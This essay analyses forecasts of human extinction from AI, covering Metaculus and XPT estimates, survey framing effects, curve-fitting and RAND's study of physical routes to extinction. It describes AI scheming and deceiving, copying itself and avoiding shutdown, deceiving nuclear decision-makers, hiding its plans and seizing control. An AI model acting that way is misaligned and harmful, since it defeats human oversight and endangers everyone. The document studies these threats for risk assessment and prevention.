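The usual reply is that almost nobody will care about Metaculus points in 2100. One forecaster estimated a 1% chance that a given user will be alive then, a 6% chance that Metaculus will still exist, and a 15% chance that the user would still care. Multiplied together, these give about a 1 in 11,000 chance that the points will matter to that user, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh them. Another reader thought the chance of being alive was higher, but it would have to be far higher to change the conclusion.

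The reply is convincing for 2100, although it also means that the points give nobody a reason to work hard on the question. It is weaker for short deadlines. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) closes in January 2036, when most of today's forecasters will still be alive. The 142 people who had answered by late 2025 gave a 2% chance. Under the squared penalty, though, a forecaster who honestly answers 2% loses only 0.0004 points if humanity survives, so lying would gain them little.

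The spread of answers also suggests that many forecasters ignore the incentive. In an early reading of lbiii's question on whether AI will reduce humanity below 5,000, the median of 44 forecasts was 1% but the mean was 19.1%. If all 44 counted equally, the upper half must have averaged at least 37%. The older question about extinction from any cause shows the same pattern. *Fixed typos* (NunoSempere, 2021), a correction to a database of forecasts, recorded a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for July 2019.

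### Percentages and odds

The format of a question can matter far more than the scoring. Alongside the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten events with their odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "1-in-X" for each risk. These are the medians for extinction by 2100:

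| Cause | As a percentage | As odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The estimates for catastrophe also fell sharply.

Lower answers are not necessarily more accurate. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT put the probability of extinction from asteroids and other causes outside human control at about 1 in 25,000, and they had data for some of those causes. The public's answer for extinction from all causes was 600 times lower. Some respondents may have chosen a probability slightly lower than that of becoming president.

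The follow-up changed both the format and the list of examples, so it can't show which mattered more. One reader of the Institute's announcement blamed the format, arguing that people usually see percentages in election predictions and odds in descriptions of lotteries, so 0.1% feels low while 1 in 1,000 feels high. Another reader blamed the rare examples and proposed testing this by giving one group the rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and another group common events as odds (1 in 6 for a die roll).

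Estimates given as percentages are unstable too. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* found that American adults most often put the chance of extinction from AI at around 1%, but their median estimate was 15%. That median is more than seven times the college graduates' 2%, though the samples and wording differed.

We don't know whether experts would be as easily swayed. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most experts already had views on AI risk and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The superforecasters' answers give this some support, since they put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001% and so evidently didn't treat 1% as the smallest number available. But the effect on the public was so large that even a small fraction of it would matter. If asking for odds lowered the superforecasters'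 estimates a thousandfold, their 0.38% for AI would become about 1 in 260,000.

An answer below 1% from a member of the public means little more than "very unlikely". Practiced forecasters can probably distinguish 1% from 0.001%, but a difference between 0.4% and 0.1% is too small to support much of an argument.

According to Morris, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but overestimate them when asked about them. Some advocates of the precautionary principle conclude that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, policymakers should treat the smaller figure as the larger one. A reader objected that people are more likely to err upward, since they seldom think about one-in-100-million events and will write 0.001% for anything extremely unlikely. If so, rounding up would inflate estimates that are already too high. The Institute planned to test comparisons, such as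 whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning. People wouldn't have to invent a number, but the choice of comparison could influence their answers, just as the list of examples may have done.

### A consistency check on Metaculus

Forecasts that nobody can score can still be checked against each other. The essay *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* criticized Metaculus for contradictory forecasts. Metaculus forecasters gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, but their answers to the Ragnarök questions implied a 12% chance that humanity would lose more than 95% of its population.

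The fairest test uses readings from about the same time. In the autumn of 2025, the three Ragnarök questions stood at 35% for a catastrophe, 27% for AI as the cause and 30% for a loss of at least 95%, which multiply to 2.8%. The other questions stood as follows:

| Outcome | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Near-extinction from AI (the product) | 2.8% | 309 to 433 per question |
| AI reduces humanity below 5,000 by 2100 | 2% | 76 |
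| Extinction by 2100 from any cause | 1% | About 1,700 |
| Extinction within 20 years, if the population falls below 400 million by 2100 | 22% | 44 |

The first and third rows can both be right, because near-extinction leaves up to 415 million people alive. A reader of the essay made this point in July 2025, when the figures were 3.5% for near-extinction from any cause and 0.5% for extinction. Those figures are consistent if about 14% of near-extinctions kill everyone. The last row supports this explanation, because applying its 22% to the 2.8% gives about 0.6% for extinction from AI, which is less than the 1% for extinction from all causes. The later deadline for near-extinction also accounts for some of the difference.

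The second row is harder to reconcile with the third. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) requires zero survivors, so AI could in principle reduce humanity below 5,000 without causing extinction. But for the 2% and 1% forecasts both to be right, somebody would have to be alive in 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI did this, and in more than half if anything besides AI could cause extinction. That is unlikely because such a small population would probably die out, so the two forecasts effectively contradict each other.

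If Metaculus rounds to whole percentages, the contradiction may be slight, since the underlying figures could be 1.5% and 1.4%. The questions also have very different numbers of forecasters, and the forecast for the below-5,000 question was only 1% when it had 44 forecasters.

Will_aldred's question creates a second conflict, this time between two questions about extinction. If humans have a 2% chance of being extinct five years after AGI, and AGI has a more than 50% chance of arriving before 2095, the chance of extinction by 2100 must be above 1%. Even the XPT's superforecasters expected advanced AI by 2060. Metaculus forecasters who expect AGI this century should therefore raise the 1% or lower the 2%.

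Metaculus forecasts imply a probability of extinction from AI between about 0.5% and 2%. This range reflects only the disagreement between questions, and the true probability could lie well outside it.

### Selection, discussion and unpacking

People who study AI risk often chose the work because they thought the risk was large. A reader discussing *Existential risk from AI survey results*, which covered researchers in the field, pointed out that its estimates were notably higher than those in three earlier anonymous surveys, including the one at Oxford in 2008. Researchers' reasons for entering the field could explain the difference, but so could their greater knowledge of the subject.

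Selection may have been subtler in the XPT. One reader of the results argued that it is much stranger for an expert than for a superforecaster to join a months-long forecasting tournament, so the experts who joined were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. The reader suggested giving participants personality tests and recruiting a third group of academics who work on unrelated subjects. The superforecasters were also selected, for their accuracy on questions that resolved within about two years. Another reader listed a few forecasters with outstanding recent records and noted that most of them gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the list was short and far from random.

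Discussion creates a different problem, because people who talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes. An average of n forecasts whose errors have a correlation of ρ is equivalent to an average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With 88 superforecasters and a correlation of 0.2, that is about five. Talking can still help if it corrects errors, but accounts from the XPT are mixed. One participant thought that strong team identities had made people stubborn, and another recalled teammates who gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

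People tend to give a higher total when they estimate its parts separately, an effect called unpacking. In an undated set of readings from the Ragnarök series, forecasters put the probability that a future catastrophe would be due to AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, "other" causes at 21%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate change at 6% and nanotechnology at 3%. These add up to 105% even without biotechnology. Unpacking probably contributed to the excess, though some of it could come from differences between the crowds answering each question or from forecasters who expected more than one catastrophe. The bias is not universal, since the XPT's superforecasters gave estimates for separate causes of extinction that added up to less than half their estimate for the total.

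### Errors in the gap between catastrophe and extinction

An error that multiplies the estimates of catastrophe and extinction by the same factor leaves the extinction ratio unchanged. If worried experts double their estimates from 5% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction to 10% and 2%, the ratio is still 20%. Selection and shared mistakes within a group probably change both estimates by roughly the same factor. In the XPT, the AI experts gave much higher estimates than the superforecasters for both outcomes, but their extinction ratio was only about 1.4 times as high.

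Other errors mainly affect the smaller number. Suppose a respondent believes the chance of catastrophe is 10% and the chance of extinction is 0.2%, but feels that 1% is the lowest sensible answer. The respondent enters 10% and 1%, and the ratio of extinction to catastrophe rises from 2% to 10%. Unpacking a total into separate causes can also inflate it. If forecasters give each of ten unlikely causes at least 0.1%, they add a full percentage point, which matters little for a 9% chance of catastrophe but could double a 1% chance of extinction. Scoring incentives instead lower the extinction estimate, and the ratio with it.

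Researchers can avoid the smallest numbers by asking directly for the ratio, which is the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill everyone. Most answers would then be percentages of a size that people have more practice using. The Ragnarök 95% question already does this for near-extinction, but its answers are unstable and have ranged from 22% to 68%.

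## How much does the extinction threshold lower the estimates?

Median forecasts of an AI disaster by 2100 fall by a factor of six at most when the question changes from catastrophe to extinction. For most other hazards, they fall by a factor of between ten and several hundred. The table shows the extinction ratio for each group that forecast both outcomes:

| Group | Thresholds | AI | Nuclear war | Engineered pathogens | Natural pathogens |
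|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008 | 1 billion deaths and extinction | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 10% loss and 95% loss | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | No figure |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 10% deaths and extinction | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| XPT experts on each hazard, 2022 | 10% deaths and extinction | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Because the thresholds differ, comparing hazards within a row is safer than comparing rows. Sandberg and Bostrom started from a billion deaths, about 15% of humanity in 2008, so the step to extinction was slightly smaller than in the XPT. The upper threshold in the Metaculus series is near-extinction. If the site's 22% forecast of extinction after a fall below 400 million people also holds for AI, the ratio of 0.55 becomes about 0.12 for full extinction, lower than the ratio for either XPT group. This conversion is rough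 because the 22% covers every cause.

AI has the highest ratio in every row except the last. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that biorisk experts gave engineered pathogens a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 1% chance of causing extinction. Only seven of them answered that survey, which followed the tournament, while 14 had answered the earlier one. The superforecasters' low ratio for engineered pathogens was partly new, because their extinction estimate had fallen about tenfold since the earlier survey while their catastrophe estimate had changed much less. Forecasters did not have to explain their pathogen estimates, so the reasons for the change are unknown.

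For nuclear war, the experts' ratio was almost four times the superforecasters'. Morris suggests that the two groups may have disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter than about the chance of a war. Members of the public gave a 10% chance of a nuclear catastrophe and a 2% chance of extinction, a ratio of 0.20. Their ratio may be high mainly because people who answer in percentages rarely give a number below 1%.

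### Earlier deadlines

The ratio for AI is much lower at nearer dates, especially among superforecasters:

| Cause and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, superforecasters | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| AI, AI experts | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Causes outside human control, superforecasters | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

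Using extinction rather than catastrophe as the threshold lowers the superforecasters' estimate of AI risk by a factor of six for 2100, but by a factor of 24 for 2050.

The most likely reason is that forecasters expect later AI systems to be more capable of killing everyone. Between 2050 and 2100, the superforecasters' median rises by 1.40 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 points for extinction, a ratio of 0.25. The AI experts' medians rise by 7 points and 1.9 points, a ratio of 0.27. The experts therefore expected those 50 years to add five times as much risk of an AI catastrophe as the superforecasters did, but the two groups nearly agreed about how often such a catastrophe would kill everyone. Subtracting medians is crude, however, and some extinctions after 2050 could result from earlier catastrophes.

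More capable AI can't explain the whole pattern, because the superforecasters' nuclear ratio also rises about ninefold between 2030 and 2100. They expected the world's nuclear stockpile to grow only slightly, from 12,900 warheads in 2030 to 13,500 in 2040. Part of the rise may be due to delay, since a war in 2027 could kill a tenth of humanity before 2030, while the last survivors might live for decades. Forecasters may also have trouble choosing between numbers as small as 0.001% and 0.0001%. If so, the ratios for 2030 mean very little.

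### The median person's ratio

All the XPT ratios above divide one median by another, which can give a different answer from the median person's own ratio. Here are three hypothetical forecasters:

| Forecaster | Catastrophe | Extinction | Own ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.8% | 0.8 |
| B | 4% | 0.04% | 0.01 |
| C | 20% | 2% | 0.1 |
| **Median** | **4%** | **0.8%** | **0.1** |

Dividing the medians gives 0.8 / 4 = 0.2, twice the median person's ratio. Now suppose B and C swap their extinction estimates. Both medians stay the same, so dividing them still gives 0.2. But B's ratio is now 0.5 and C's is 0.002, which makes the median person's ratio 0.5. The same published medians can therefore come from groups with very different views about how deadly a catastrophe would be.

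The summaries of the XPT by Hadshar and Morris give only the medians for each question. However, the Forecasting Research Institute has released the tournament's anonymized data and code in a public repository, xpt-lib, so anyone can measure how much the extinction threshold lowers the XPT estimates by dividing each participant's extinction estimate by their catastrophe estimate.

The typical ratio could be quite far from 0.18, because the answers vary so much. The highest superforecaster estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Seven of 163 participants answered exactly zero, which makes their ratio zero, or undefined if their estimate for catastrophe was also zero.

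The Metaculus figure of 0.55 doesn't have this problem, because the 95% question asks for the ratio directly.

### Why do AI estimates fall less?

The main explanation is that a hostile AI could pursue survivors, while a war or a disease cannot. XPT participants noted that a nuclear war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would have reason to target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. One team thought that a single uncontacted tribe could preserve humanity through the worst possible biological attack if it isolated itself completely. These protections depend on distance and on nobody looking for the survivors. An AI trying to kill everyone could keep looking and try another method if one failed.

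Several XPT teams doubted that an AI would bother to hunt down people in remote places. This is a reason to put the risk of extinction well below the risk of catastrophe, but AI would still be more likely than nuclear war to reach those people.

Whether a threat is hostile may matter less than how widely its effects spread. In the Oxford survey, nanotech weapons and nanotech accidents both had a ratio of 0.5, even though accidents involve no enemy. Respondents may have been thinking of machines that copy themselves and spread everywhere. Similarly, an AI could kill everyone without seeking out survivors if it made the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect.

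The biorisk experts' high ratio could also fit this explanation. Williams suggests they may have been considering routes the tournament's other questions did not cover, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose. Part of their estimate for engineered pathogens would then be an estimate of the risk from AI.

Another, less flattering explanation for the high ratio is that people who take AI catastrophe seriously may already be imagining total defeat when they answer. People can easily picture a nuclear war that kills a billion people and then ends, because wars have ended before. The best-known stories about AI end with machines in control and humanity dead, so a forecaster considering an AI catastrophe may overlook disasters that kill many people but not everyone.

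If this is right, more worried groups should have higher ratios, and they do. In the 2023 project with skeptics and concerned experts, dividing the estimate for extinction or unrecoverable collapse by the estimate for the death of 60% of humanity gives 0.63 for the concerned group and 0.12 for the skeptics. In the XPT, the best reciprocal scorers were less worried about AI than other participants, and their ratios were only 0.05 for superforecasters and 0.08 for AI experts. But the main explanation predicts the same pattern, because someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful has reason to think both that a catastrophe is likely and that nobody would survive it.

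The superforecasters' estimates are better evidence for the main explanation. Their median estimate for an AI catastrophe was only about 2%, half their figure for nuclear weapons, yet their ratio for AI was nearly ten times their ratio for nuclear weapons. Worry about AI therefore can't be the whole reason for the difference. Even a skeptical forecaster may have been picturing a takeover when choosing that 2%.

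The views of the 2023 project's skeptics also depended on whether AI could act for itself. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the skeptics' estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body found that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics gave such a finding by 2030 about a 1% chance. The finding would presumably also raise their estimate for smaller catastrophes, so this change in their estimate supports the main explanation only weakly.

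If forecasters overlooked AI disasters with many survivors, their estimates for catastrophe are too low, but their estimates for extinction could still be right. To find out which explanation is right, researchers could ask forecasters separately about catastrophes in which humans lose control of AI and those in which people use AI as a weapon, then compare the ratios.

### Fitting a curve to smaller disasters

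A few people have tried to calculate the chance of extinction from the chances of smaller disasters, by fitting a curve to the smaller ones and extending it. The usual choice is a power law:

P(at least a share x of humanity dies) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest share at which the curve applies, and α sets how steeply the probability falls. Raising the share from 10% to 100% multiplies the probability by 10^−α, so α also fixes the extinction ratio. The superforecasters' ratio for AI corresponds to an α of about 0.75, and their ratio for nuclear weapons to about 1.7. A curve that fits one hazard would therefore give badly wrong estimates for another.

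The pathogen questions allow a test, because XPT participants also forecast the chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity. The table extends a power law from their estimates for 1% and 10%, and compares the result with their actual estimate for extinction:

| Hazard and group | More than 1% | More than 10% | Extinction by power law | Actual estimate for extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
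| Engineered, superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 10.25% | 3% | 0.88% | 1% |
| Natural, superforecasters | 3.63% | 1% | 0.28% | 0.0018% |
| Natural, biorisk experts | 8.14% | 0.85% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The power law fits the biorisk experts' estimate for engineered pathogens well. For the superforecasters, it gives a figure 16 times too high for engineered pathogens and about 150 times too high for natural ones, much as it does for natural pandemics in the Oxford survey. Their estimates for smaller disasters would not have revealed such a steep drop.

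Other curves depend on their own assumptions. One analyst started from Metaculus forecasts of a 9.6% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity and a 7.2% chance that it would kill more than 95%, and calculated a 2.84% chance of extinction. The ratio of 2.84% to 9.6% is 0.30, but the analyst had assumed that every loss between 95% and 100% was equally likely. With today's population, that makes fewer than 83 million survivors exactly as likely as 332 million to 415 million. Almost all of the 2.84% comes from losses between 95% and 100%, and the forecasts don't show how probability is distributed within that range.

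Estimates of extinction risk from war based on past death tolls can depend heavily on the type of curve fitted to the data. Stephen Clare fitted a power law to deaths in past wars and estimated a 0.95% chance that a war would cause extinction between 2023 and 2099, or about 0.012% a year. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Vasco Grilo got almost the same annual figure from a power law, but exactly zero from a generalized Pareto distribution, a more flexible curve that can reach zero. The two curves fitted the data about equally well. Grilo tried 111 types of curve and preferred an estimate of about 1 in 16 trillion a year.

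Grilo's main objection to the power law is that it has no upper limit. It makes the step from 800 million deaths to 8 billion as likely as the step from 8 billion to 80 billion, even though 80 billion deaths are impossible with today's population. Grilo argues that the curve increasingly overestimates the risk as the death toll rises. This matters a great deal for the extinction ratio, because the step from catastrophe to extinction is the last one before deaths would exceed the population.

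Clare conceded that 0.012% was too high but thought that Grilo had overcorrected. New weapons and globalization have changed how large a war can be, so a war from the 1820s may be a poor guide to the next one. Clare also found it hard to believe that a world with 12,000 nuclear warheads would destroy itself only once in 15 trillion years. Grilo replied that the figure was only a starting point based on history, and that the power to prevent damage usually grows along with the power to cause it.

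*Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (Grilo, 2024) applied the same method to data on conflicts from 1400 to 2000 and got very different results. The generalized Pareto distribution, which had given zero for wars, gave an annual chance of 0.035% for extinction and 0.246% for losing at least 10% of humanity. That implies an extinction ratio of 0.14. Averaging all 111 types of curve gives a ratio of 0.85, because a few assume very heavy tails. Some of these curves give around a 5% chance of extinction a year, which would have left humanity about a 1 in 28 trillion chance of surviving those six centuries.

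The result also depends on how many years go into the fit. A power law fitted to the deadliest half of the years gives roughly Clare's 0.012%. Fitted only to the deadliest 32 years, it gives a figure more than 10 million times lower. Grilo prefers the deadliest years because they are closest to the disaster being estimated. But deaths in even the worst year in the data came to only about 1% of humanity, so the curve has to extend to death tolls ten times larger than any in the data to reach a catastrophe, and a hundred times larger to reach extinction. The death tolls for earlier centuries are also uncertain. Grilo scaled them up to allow for missing records, using estimates from a conflict researcher who called them "not much better than a wild-assed guess".

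There is no comparable record of death tolls from AI to fit. Grilo does not apply the war estimate to AI and agrees that a similarly tiny annual probability of extinction from AI would make no sense.

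## What did RAND conclude about the physical routes to extinction?

Three researchers at RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, studied the physical means by which AI could kill everyone. Curves fitted to past wars can't show how AI might kill the last survivors. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, wrote the resulting paper, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), with Lathrop and Moon, one an engineer and the other a mathematician.

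The RAND team started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Vermeer explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. One convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis. The team considered only whether AI could kill everyone if it tried, not whether it would want to.

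RAND defined extinction as a "complete wipeout of our species", so a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. This is stricter than the XPT's definition, because Vermeer thinks even a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

The team chose three hazards commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out what AI would have to do to kill everyone with each. This method can show that a route to extinction exists, but it is much weaker evidence that there is none, because the researchers may have missed one. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since it could survive even if several scenarios were fairly plausible.

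### Nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer wrote, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors who could rebuild the population. There are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison is only suggestive, since less ash might still be enough to kill every human.

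Nuclear winter is also hard to predict. The National Academies noted that uncertainty accumulates at each step from the war to its effects on people, and that plausible nuclear wars today would involve far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, when scientists first described nuclear winter. RAND's test case, in which every warhead is launched, is therefore extreme. Even so, a Lancet study from October 2026 classed both nuclear war and malicious use of AI as extinction threats, though unlikely ones, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026).

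The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, lists three ways AI might start a nuclear war: a government gives AI a role in nuclear decisions, AI deceives the people who make them, or AI takes control without authorization. The RAND team concluded that strict safeguards prevent this "at present" but that the situation could change, according to ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). Weaker safeguards would make a nuclear catastrophe more likely, but RAND's reasons for expecting survivors would still apply because the weapons would be no deadlier.

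A pathogen could kill almost everyone and still leave a large population. Vermeer gives the example of a disease that kills 99.99% of people, which would leave more than 800,000 alive. That death rate is far above the 95% threshold for near-extinction, but a disease would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to reduce the population to the XPT's extinction cut-off of 5,000.

The team thought the main obstacle would be reaching communities that isolated themselves once they knew about the pandemic. AI would have to take further action to find and kill them. The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. In Scientific American, Vermeer went slightly further and called pandemics a plausible extinction threat. ABC News points out that people, not autonomous AI, would oversee and carry out the attack that the report outlined.

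The XPT's superforecasters and biorisk experts also disagreed about how often a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen would kill everyone. RAND's analysis does not show which group is closer to the truth, but it does show that they would need to agree on whether an attacker could reach people who had isolated themselves.

The third route is malicious geoengineering, which means deliberately changing the climate to cause harm. The team thought people could survive ordinary global warming by moving, if necessary to the poles. However, some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The team called this a true extinction threat and "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as The Sociable reports, but added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing it. An attacker would have to organize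 very large-scale chemical manufacturing while hiding its purpose and effects.

Isolation would protect nobody from such heat, or from the changes to the atmosphere that some XPT participants imagined. An attacker who had done enough to kill most of humanity this way might therefore need to do little more to kill the rest.

RAND also considered attacks that combine several methods, in which no single method would have to kill everyone. It warned too that a population large enough to recover might still die out, because the collapse of society would leave it more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points make RAND's separate conclusions about each method less reassuring. But the same remote places offer protection from several hazards, so survivors of one attack would be more likely than average to survive the next.

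### What AI would need

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon concluded that AI could not cause human extinction unless it had all four of these:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not discover its plan
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

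A catastrophe would require much less of an AI than extinction would. An AI that misled a government into launching missiles would need to be persuasive, but it would not need the goal of killing everyone or the ability to keep working after the war. People could also use AI to make a weapon, and the AI would then need no harmful objective of its own. RAND's findings therefore support the view that mass death is much easier to cause than extinction, although RAND did not measure the difference.

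The main difference between catastrophe and extinction may be that, to cause extinction, AI would have to keep operating without people. If AI released a deadly pathogen today, RAND wrote, the infrastructure it depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. By killing most of humanity, AI could therefore disable itself before it reached the last isolated groups.

This protection will weaken as robots become more common and more capable. A separate RAND paper recommends that policymakers prepare for the possibility that a single software update would give hostile AI control of millions of robots. But to replace human maintainers completely, the robots would also have to run power stations, make spare parts and repair each other.

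A list of four requirements can make extinction seem less likely than it is. Suppose each has a 20% chance of being met by some date. If they are independent, the chance that AI meets all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If the same advance would produce all of them, the chance could be as high as 20%. The true relationship is probably in between, since AI that is very good at planning would find it easier both to deceive people and to gain control of physical systems. The AI's objective is less closely related to its abilities.

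The four requirements also serve as warning signs, and Vermeer thinks some of them may already be developing. He wrote that companies are trying to build more autonomous AI and have observed AI that can scheme and deceive. He thinks someone could plausibly create AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps without intending to.

Moon has since co-written a paper on a more general way to measure the danger. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems.

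Noticing the signs early matters because it may be very hard to stop such an AI later. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three emergency measures against AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity:

- **Electromagnetic pulses:** nuclear explosions in space might disable the electronics that AI runs on. It could take about 150 of them to affect a tenth of the Earth's land, and other nuclear powers might mistake them for an attack.
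- **A global internet shutdown:** this would disrupt essential services and probably not work fully, because the internet has so many alternative connections.
- **Specialized AI that hunts the rogue AI:** this is still speculative, and people could lose control of the hunter too.

Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI and that preventing one is therefore paramount. This is less reassuring than the argument that humans are too numerous and dispersed to wipe out. The two are consistent, however, because governments might be unable to stop a rogue AI that could kill billions of people but not everyone.

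### Recommendations without a probability

The RAND report gives no probability of extinction. According to Vermeer, forecasters often put the chance that AI will cause extinction by 2100 at between 0% and 10%, but the team doubted that such predictions help policymakers. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, similarly notes that every possible cause of extinction requires events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened, which leads to deep uncertainty. RAND (2024), an earlier assessment that Lathrop and Moon also worked on, covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change, and did give numerical estimates of likelihood where its authors thought this was feasible.

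The 2025 report gives no probability of extinction, so it can't show which forecasters are right. Vermeer's summary is that extinction would be very hard for AI to achieve but is not completely out of the question. Both the XPT's superforecasters, who put the chance at 0.38% by 2100, and the AI experts, who put it at 3%, could agree with that.

Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the gases that warm the planet most and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would make people safer whether the danger came from AI or from other people. He also considers AI safety research worthwhile, even for those who doubt that AI could cause extinction, because it would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

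He rejects shutting down AI development as a precaution. He thinks people care a great deal about the benefits of AI and should not give them up to avoid a "potential but highly uncertain catastrophe". The three scenarios provide little support for this conclusion, because whether the benefits justify the risk depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is, which the team chose not to estimate.

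### Objections to the report

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organization that works on threats to humanity's survival, replied a month after the report came out with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that the RAND team had given no reason why advanced AI would limit itself to three known hazards, and that they had in effect tried to predict the choices of something much smarter than themselves.

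History supports this objection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that nuclear weapons increased the destructive power of the world's explosives ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. A team studying the physical routes to extinction in 1925 would have left out nuclear war, the first hazard on RAND's list. If AI speeds up scientific progress, equally important inventions could arrive much faster.

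A reader of the Observatory's reply answered that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asked for an example of a strategy that RAND had missed. The request is reasonable but hard to meet, because nobody can describe a weapon that hasn't been invented. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had the same trouble explaining how AI would end humanity. ABC News reports that he wrote it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". The lack of an example is therefore weak evidence against unknown routes, but it means that an estimate of their probability rests on judgment about how powerful AI will become, not on any analysis of the routes themselves.

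The Observatory's main objection was that AI could take control first and kill people later. It gave the example of the Netherlands, which had 9 million people and surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150, or about 0.01% of the population. AI that had gained control in a similar way could then cause extinction by any means and over any period, if that were its goal.

The comparison shows that taking control can require far fewer deaths than RAND's scenarios do, but the Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to survive. People who believed that AI meant to kill everyone would have much less reason to surrender, so AI would have to hide its intentions, as RAND assumed, or become so powerful that resistance made no difference.

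One commenter defended RAND by saying that it had deliberately considered only ways of killing everyone, and that bringing in loss of control unfairly changed the question. Someone replied that control makes killing easier, as historical genocides show, and that AI in control would have no need to hurry. The reply is convincing for three of RAND's four requirements. AI that already governed the world would control the key physical systems, would no longer need to hide from anyone who could stop it, and could keep human maintainers alive until it had robots to replace them. The reply doesn't establish the fourth requirement, the objective of causing extinction, because AI that could kill everyone might not aim to do so.

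For pathogens, RAND explicitly said that extinction would require AI to reach isolated groups and kill them. The objection that RAND overlooked AI pursuing survivors applies better to its conclusion about nuclear war. The Observatory quotes RAND as concluding that "a single nuclear winter" is unlikely to cause extinction. Survivors could rebuild, but only if whatever started the war then left them alone.

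Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon do not seem to have published a reply to the Observatory. They concede part of its case in their own discussion of combined attacks, where they accept that a capable adversary would not have to rely on one method.

RAND's scenarios also leave out slow displacement, which the Observatory did not mention either. AI systems could gradually acquire most of the world's land, energy and water because they could pay more for them than people could. The human population might then dwindle over several centuries. The AI systems would not need to aim for extinction, and they would have nothing to hide if every step were legal. RAND concluded that extinction was implausible in its three scenarios unless someone intended it, which may be true of sudden attacks but does not follow for a slow decline.

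## If AI systems took control, how many people would die?

RAND asked whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Several other researchers estimate how many people would die if AI had already taken control. They estimate the chance of a takeover separately because its success depends on what AI can do and how well people defend themselves, while survival also depends on what AI does with its power afterwards.

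Paul Christiano, the former head of alignment at OpenAI, published these estimates in 2023:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| By AI systems that humans build | 15% |
| By smarter AI that those systems build later | 7% |
| **Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| Because of a takeover | 11% |
| For other reasons, such as a more destructive war | 9% |
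| **Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI** | **46%** |

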